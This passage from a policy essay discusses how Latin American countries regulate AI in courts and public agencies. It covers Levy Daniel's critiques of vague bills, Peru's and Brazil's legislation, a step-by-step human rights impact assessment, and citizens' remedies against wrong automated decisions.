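Her objection about who decides does not depend on accuracy. Even if ChatGPT had cited the correct rules on fees and predicted the outcome perfectly, the family and the insurer would have been entitled to a judge who weighed the facts and gave reasons for the result. The Constitutional Court likewise prohibits AI from replacing a judge's reasoning, however well the software performs.

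Padilla's best reply, which he gave on the radio, is that a clerk could have given him the same text. Judges rely on clerks, and Levy Daniel accepts help with drafting. But the comparison works only if the judge reads the draft critically and could defend it without the assistant. Reading critically may become harder as models improve, because a judge who rarely finds mistakes has less reason to keep looking for them.

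The comparison with clerks also leaves out how the judges chose their tools. A court hires its clerks under public rules, but Padilla chose a company's chatbot himself and Quiñones approved Meta's platform for a single hearing. Even if both products had worked perfectly, the judges would have owed the public an explanation of why they needed them.

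## What should the law require, and what can citizens do when a system harms them?

The Colombian and Brazilian rules on AI in the courts don't apply to ministries, police forces or city governments. Only a general law would impose similar duties on those bodies, and legislators across Latin America have introduced many bills meant to do so. Levy Daniel thinks most of these bills are too vague to change what officials do.

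### Principles without procedures

In her February 2025 commentary, Levy Daniel named eight countries whose legislatures had considered AI bills and predicted that most of the bills would fail. She complained that many don't define AI clearly and that some give the executive too much power to decide when and how the rules apply. They usually mention human rights in passing, without any procedure for protecting them.

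Procedures matter because people can enforce them. If the law gave the city 15 days to recheck a disputed record, Ana, the applicant who lost her rent subsidy because of an outdated employment record, could demand an answer by that deadline. A general requirement that public software be fair would do little for her.

Levy Daniel repeated the criticism at a webinar on 19 February 2025. The transcript, Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), lists her as a senior program manager at the Trust and Safety Foundation. She said that "AI safety" has no settled meaning in the region and no perfect translation into Spanish. The bills are also unclear about what governments should require of the companies that supply AI systems, most of which are developed abroad.

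She also said, though not in her commentary, that the region should set specific safety requirements for the public sector, because people cannot opt out of the processes that governments automate. This is a good reason to regulate the state more strictly than private companies, since a customer who distrusts a bank's software can often change banks, while Ana cannot apply to another city's housing office.

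### Peru, Costa Rica and Brazil

Peru passed the region's first AI law in July 2023. Levy Daniel agrees with civil society groups that the law is declaratory because it promotes ethical and transparent AI without concrete measures to achieve it. But later in the same commentary, she lists it among the texts that require impact evaluations, transparency and public registers. Both descriptions can be true only if the law states these duties without explaining how to carry them out.

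Her judgment applies better to Peru's 2023 statute than to its current rules. In September 2025 the government issued regulations under the law, which ban some uses of AI and impose duties on high-risk ones. Her statement that Peru had the region's only AI law is also out of date, since El Salvador passed a law to promote AI within weeks of her commentary.

Costa Rican legislators presented a bill written by ChatGPT. It would require developers to reduce bias, use diverse data and audit their algorithms periodically. Levy Daniel objects that the bill contains no further steps. An auditor would need to know, for example, how often to test a system and what result counts as a failure. It is unconfirmed whether the bill has advanced as of late 2026.

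She considers Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, one of the most developed in the region. It includes duties to document and evaluate AI systems, and a detailed method for assessing their impact. She credits a three-year discussion that involved the relevant stakeholders for this. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after it attracted almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato (2024).

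The bill then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026, the Chamber's president said that deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). In July, Startupi reported that the vote would wait until after the elections (*Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). By 1 October, the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). It was still in the Chamber on 5 November (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). Whether deputies have voted since then is unconfirmed.

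Two narrower Brazilian bills are also relevant. PL 846/2026 would govern AI in the public sector, the area Levy Daniel singled out at the webinar. A Chamber committee approved the other, a consumer bill, in June 2026. It includes a right to human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). However, a person who applies for a state benefit may not count as a consumer.

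Brazil's experience complicates Levy Daniel's advice to legislate slowly and with wide participation. That process produced the bill she rates highest, but nearly two years after the Senate vote it was still not in force, so it protected nobody. Peru, by contrast, passed a law first and added detail two years later.

### Why not one law for the whole region?

Levy Daniel argued in July 2023 that Latin America should not follow a single template. She was responding to Elisabeth Sylvan and Armando Guio Español of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who had recommended steps on generative AI, including a regional alliance. She wrote that countries in the region differ in wealth, geopolitical power, strength of democracy and respect for rights. Some had an AI strategy and were drafting rules, while others had neither.

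She also warned that governments can borrow from each other's laws in harmful ways. Venezuela, El Salvador and Nicaragua had passed criminal laws that officials used to censor speech, and authoritarian governments had copied problematic parts of NetzDG, a German law on illegal online content. If a regional model required the state to vet AI tools, an authoritarian government could likewise use it to justify controlling them.

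She also worried that policies often lapse when governments change. One Argentine administration published an AI strategy at the end of its term, and the next ignored it. By February 2025 Argentina's government was promoting light regulation to attract investors, while Brazil favoured regulation. At the webinar she predicted that some countries would follow the new US administration towards deregulation. A statute offers some protection against such reversals, because a new president can simply ignore a strategy but usually needs the legislature to repeal a law.

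By 2025 Levy Daniel had become more hopeful about regional cooperation. Ministers and officials from 20 countries had met in Montevideo in 2024 and approved a declaration on AI and a roadmap for the following year. Seventeen countries had adopted a separate declaration in Cartagena. But no mechanism made governments keep these promises, and the roadmap didn't address AI safety. Levy Daniel wants regional agreements to contain specific actions, common definitions and human rights impact assessments. She also suggests that regional AI safety institutes could help countries that lack the resources to act alone.

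Levy Daniel doesn't explain how to make governments comply. One way is to build on the American Convention on Human Rights, which already binds most countries in the region and has a court to interpret it. The convention would also still bind a state after a change of government, unless the state withdrew.

### Rights-based or risk-based rules?

Most of the region's bills follow the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 (Levy Daniel gives July). The Act is risk-based regulation, which sorts AI systems by level of risk and attaches duties to each level. Levy Daniel prefers rights-based regulation, which starts from the rights a system must respect, whatever its level of risk. She relies on an argument from Access Now, a digital rights organisation, that the EU approach is incompatible with human rights because it accepts some risk if a system meets certain requirements.

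The choice would matter little to Ana, since the EU Act treats software that decides who qualifies for public benefits as high-risk. It could matter more if her city's chatbot told her the wrong deadline for an appeal. For most chatbots, the Act imposes lighter duties, mainly to tell users they are dealing with a machine. A rights-based law would require the city to consider how a wrong answer could cause someone to lose their home.

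Access Now's argument goes too far if it means that a rights-based law would accept no risk, because human rights law permits limits on many rights if they have a legal basis and a legitimate aim and are necessary and proportionate. But a government must show that no less harmful measure would achieve the aim. Under a purely risk-based law, an agency could meet every listed requirement without showing that it needed the system, which is Levy Daniel's first concern.

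The two approaches can also overlap. Brazil's bill uses levels of risk, but bases them on an assessment of how each tool affects people's lives and fundamental rights. A rights-based regulator would have to set priorities too, since no agency has the staff to study every chatbot as closely as a system that ranks poor households.

Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an Argentine economist, argues for enabling, flexible regulation. There are good reasons for flexibility. Detailed technical rules can become outdated before a legislature finishes debating them, and small states may lack the staff to enforce a law written for Europe. Heavy paperwork could also leave only large foreign suppliers able to sell to the government.

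But flexible laws leave more decisions to the executive, and Levy Daniel criticises bills for this. A ministry that both uses AI and writes the rules can relax them when they become inconvenient. The statute could reasonably set out citizens' rights to notice, reasons and appeal, and leave technical standards to regulations that officials can update.

### A human rights impact assessment, step by step

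Levy Daniel wants the law to require human rights impact assessments but doesn't set out a method. *Inter-American Standards and State Use of AI for Rights-Affecting Determinations* (Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara, 2024), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), provides one for Latin American states. The steps below come from that framework, with Ana's city added as an illustration.

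**Scoping.** Officials first identify the problem they want to solve and check whether they have enough information to understand it and enough suitable data to run the software. If either is missing, they should try another approach or fill the gap first. Ana's city might stop here, because an employment database that is months out of date cannot reliably show who needs help.

If the data are good enough, the city works through four further questions with outside experts and the people the system would affect.

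1. Is software suited to the task? Some decisions depend on human judgment, and some goals have no adequate measure in the data.
2. Is the system reliable? Independent specialists should be able to examine its source code, training data and test results for errors, bias and security flaws.
3. Would it work in this particular setting? The city looks at which groups it could harm and whether staff would trust its scores too readily.
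4. Is its use adequate, necessary and proportionate? "Necessary" means that it is the least harmful way to achieve the aim. If a short form and a check by staff would work as well with less personal data, the city should choose them.

Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara reject some uses outright, including predictive policing and facial recognition by the state. They go further than the court in Buenos Aires, which allowed the city to restart its system under proper controls.

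**Design and testing.** The city now writes public rules on what the software may do and when staff must override it. It trains the staff, sets a budget, decides how to measure success and adds safeguards for people at particular risk. It then runs a small pilot, compares it with a control setting and publishes the results. This would settle a question Levy Daniel leaves open by allowing a trial before full adoption, but only after officials have justified the idea.

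Once the system is running, a body independent of the housing office supervises it. People must be able to use the service and contest its decisions without technical obstacles, so the city can't offer appeals only through an app.

**Monitoring.** The city repeats its audits and impact assessments, and breaks down the results by gender, ethnicity, income and other characteristics. It also studies complaints. If most successful appeals came from people who had just lost their jobs, the city would know that its employment data was at fault. At the end of each review, the city asks whether the state should keep using the system.

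A small municipality could hardly have the resources to apply the whole framework to every tool. The public body responsible for a project also runs its assessment, which gives that body an incentive to approve its own plan. Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara try to limit this risk through outside experts, publication and independent oversight. They also say people should be able to challenge an assessment on human rights grounds, so a court could reject one that merely justified a decision already made.

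### Does publishing information help?

Peru's law and several of the region's bills call for public registers of AI systems. The usefulness of these registers depends on the information they contain. Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara want governments to disclose each system's legal basis, supplier, budget, data and performance, along with the reasons for adopting it, its impact assessments and the ways to seek review.

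Gutiérrez found that existing registers fall well short of this. Even in Colombia, which has the most systems on record, a citizen can learn that a system exists and still not know whether it works.

Those findings cover only what governments publish. To show that registers improve accountability, researchers would need cases in which an entry led someone to contest a decision, or led an agency to correct or abandon a system. The published figures from Colombia don't include any. A register can still help journalists and lawyers find systems worth investigating, but Ana is unlikely to search one before she knows that software ranked her, so she needs a notice with her decision letter.

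Trade secrets are a weak excuse for withholding the reasons for a decision. Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara cite a United Nations committee's view that human rights law protects the interests of human authors but not a company's intellectual property. They conclude that commercial interests must not prevent people from understanding a decision that affects their rights. Colombia's secrecy over the Sisbén formula is a harder case because it doesn't rest on trade secrets.

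### What can a person do about a wrong decision?

Levy Daniel writes more about justifying systems than about repairing the harm they do. She defends the right to know why a government chose a system, and in her 2022 article she relayed the question of whether workers in the job-matching example could get a justification for the results. None of her four main texts sets out an appeal procedure.

Alimonti and Cavalcanti de Alcântara fill much of this gap by applying the American Convention and the Inter-American Court's rulings to automated decisions. Their standards would give Ana four protections:

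- **Notice.** The city tells her that software helped to decide her application, and how she can challenge the result.
- **Reasons.** It explains in plain language that her employment record lowered her score, and what part staff played in the decision.
- **Human review.** An official examines her evidence and can change the result. Someone who merely confirms that the software ran correctly has not reviewed the decision.
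- **An effective remedy.** She can appeal quickly, first within the administration and then in court. If the city violated her rights, it must repair the harm and prevent a repetition, which here would mean paying the missed subsidy and fixing the database.

The state also carries the burden of proof, so the city has to show that its decision about Ana was not discriminatory or arbitrary. She does not have to show that the algorithm discriminated against her, which would be almost impossible without access to its code and data. A government therefore should not use a system whose results it cannot explain.

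Brazil's Emergency Aid would have failed this standard because it offered no administrative appeal. Appeals are also too slow for some harms. Buenos Aires police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days over a mistaken database entry. He needed someone to check his identity before his arrest or within hours of it. For harms that happen this fast, the law has to require human verification before officials act.

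People can already use some of these protections without an AI law. They can request public information and, where data protection law allows it, ask to see and correct their records. A public defender or ombudsman may help. In Colombia a person can file a *tutela*, as the autistic boy's mother did against her insurer. Someone who has exhausted the national courts can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, but such cases often take years, which is too slow for a family that has lost its rent subsidy and needs a decision before the next payment is due.
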